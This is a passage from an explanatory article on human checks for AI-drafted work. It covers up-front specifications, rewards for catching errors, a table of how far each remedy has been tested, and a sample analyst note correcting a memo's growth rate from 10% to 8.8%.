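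Fahn and Li argue that firms should also move checks earlier, into specifications and tests. Software teams can no longer read every line that AI writes, so the better ones work harder to define what counts as correct before the code is written. For the cold-storage memo, the manager could have asked for revenue growth from 2021 to 2025, compounded annually, excluding warehouses that supermarkets run for themselves. He could also have supplied a spreadsheet that calculates the rate from the two market sizes, which would have given 8.8% instead of 10%. If he had asked for a paragraph on government policy, the analyst might have found the subsidy. A specification is therefore one of the few measures that can prevent an omission, but only if someone thinks of the topic in advance.

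Fahn and Li accept that no one can fully specify a strategy or a policy analysis. For such work, they propose that firms reward people for catching subtle errors and challenging plausible but wrong conclusions, and even promote them for it. They fear that firms will otherwise narrow jobs to tasks that are easy to measure. Their proposal would need a safeguard, because people whose promotion depends on finding errors have an incentive to report errors that don't exist.

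Most of the evidence comes from experiments, and even the professionals who took part worked on cases chosen by researchers. The table shows how far each measure has been tested.

| Measure | Controlled tests | Use at work |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic-light ratings | Physicians with written cases | Proposal |
| Holding back the AI's answer | Online workers, pathologists, clinicians | Proposal |
| Separate answers with a tiebreaker | Simulation from existing judgments | Proposal |
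| Rewards or accountability for accuracy | Students, online participants, pilots | Professional rules impose accountability, with unknown effects on AI errors |
| Sources and marked uncertainty | Online participants | Common in AI tools |
| Automatic citation checkers | Indirect evidence on people's scrutiny | Law firms and courts use them |
| Planted test errors | Mainly a way to measure other remedies | Routine in airport screening, a proposal for AI output |
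| One named checker, written records, attached sources | None for AI output | Some professional rules require records, otherwise proposals |
| Specifications and tests | None for memos | Routine in software, a proposal for memos |

### A three-line note for the memo

The analyst could have put several of these measures into practice with about ten minutes of checking and a short note at the top of her email:

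> AI drafted this memo. I vouch for the two market sizes and the growth rate, but not yet for the rest. I opened the trade association's report and recalculated the growth rate from the market sizes on page 14, $300 million and $420 million. Growth was 8.8% a year from 2021 to 2025, not the 10% in the draft. I haven't checked the competitor table or whether the memo omits anything important, such as subsidies. Someone should check both before we use this with the client.

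The manager would have put the right growth rate on his slide and could have copied the second line into the notes. He would have known that nobody had looked for a subsidy, though still not that there was one. "Someone should check" is the weakest part of the note, and he would need to replace "someone" with a name.

A note like this could also reassure people too much, as citations do. An analyst could write "I opened the report" without opening it, and a busy manager might believe her. But she knows he can use the page number to check her claim in a minute.
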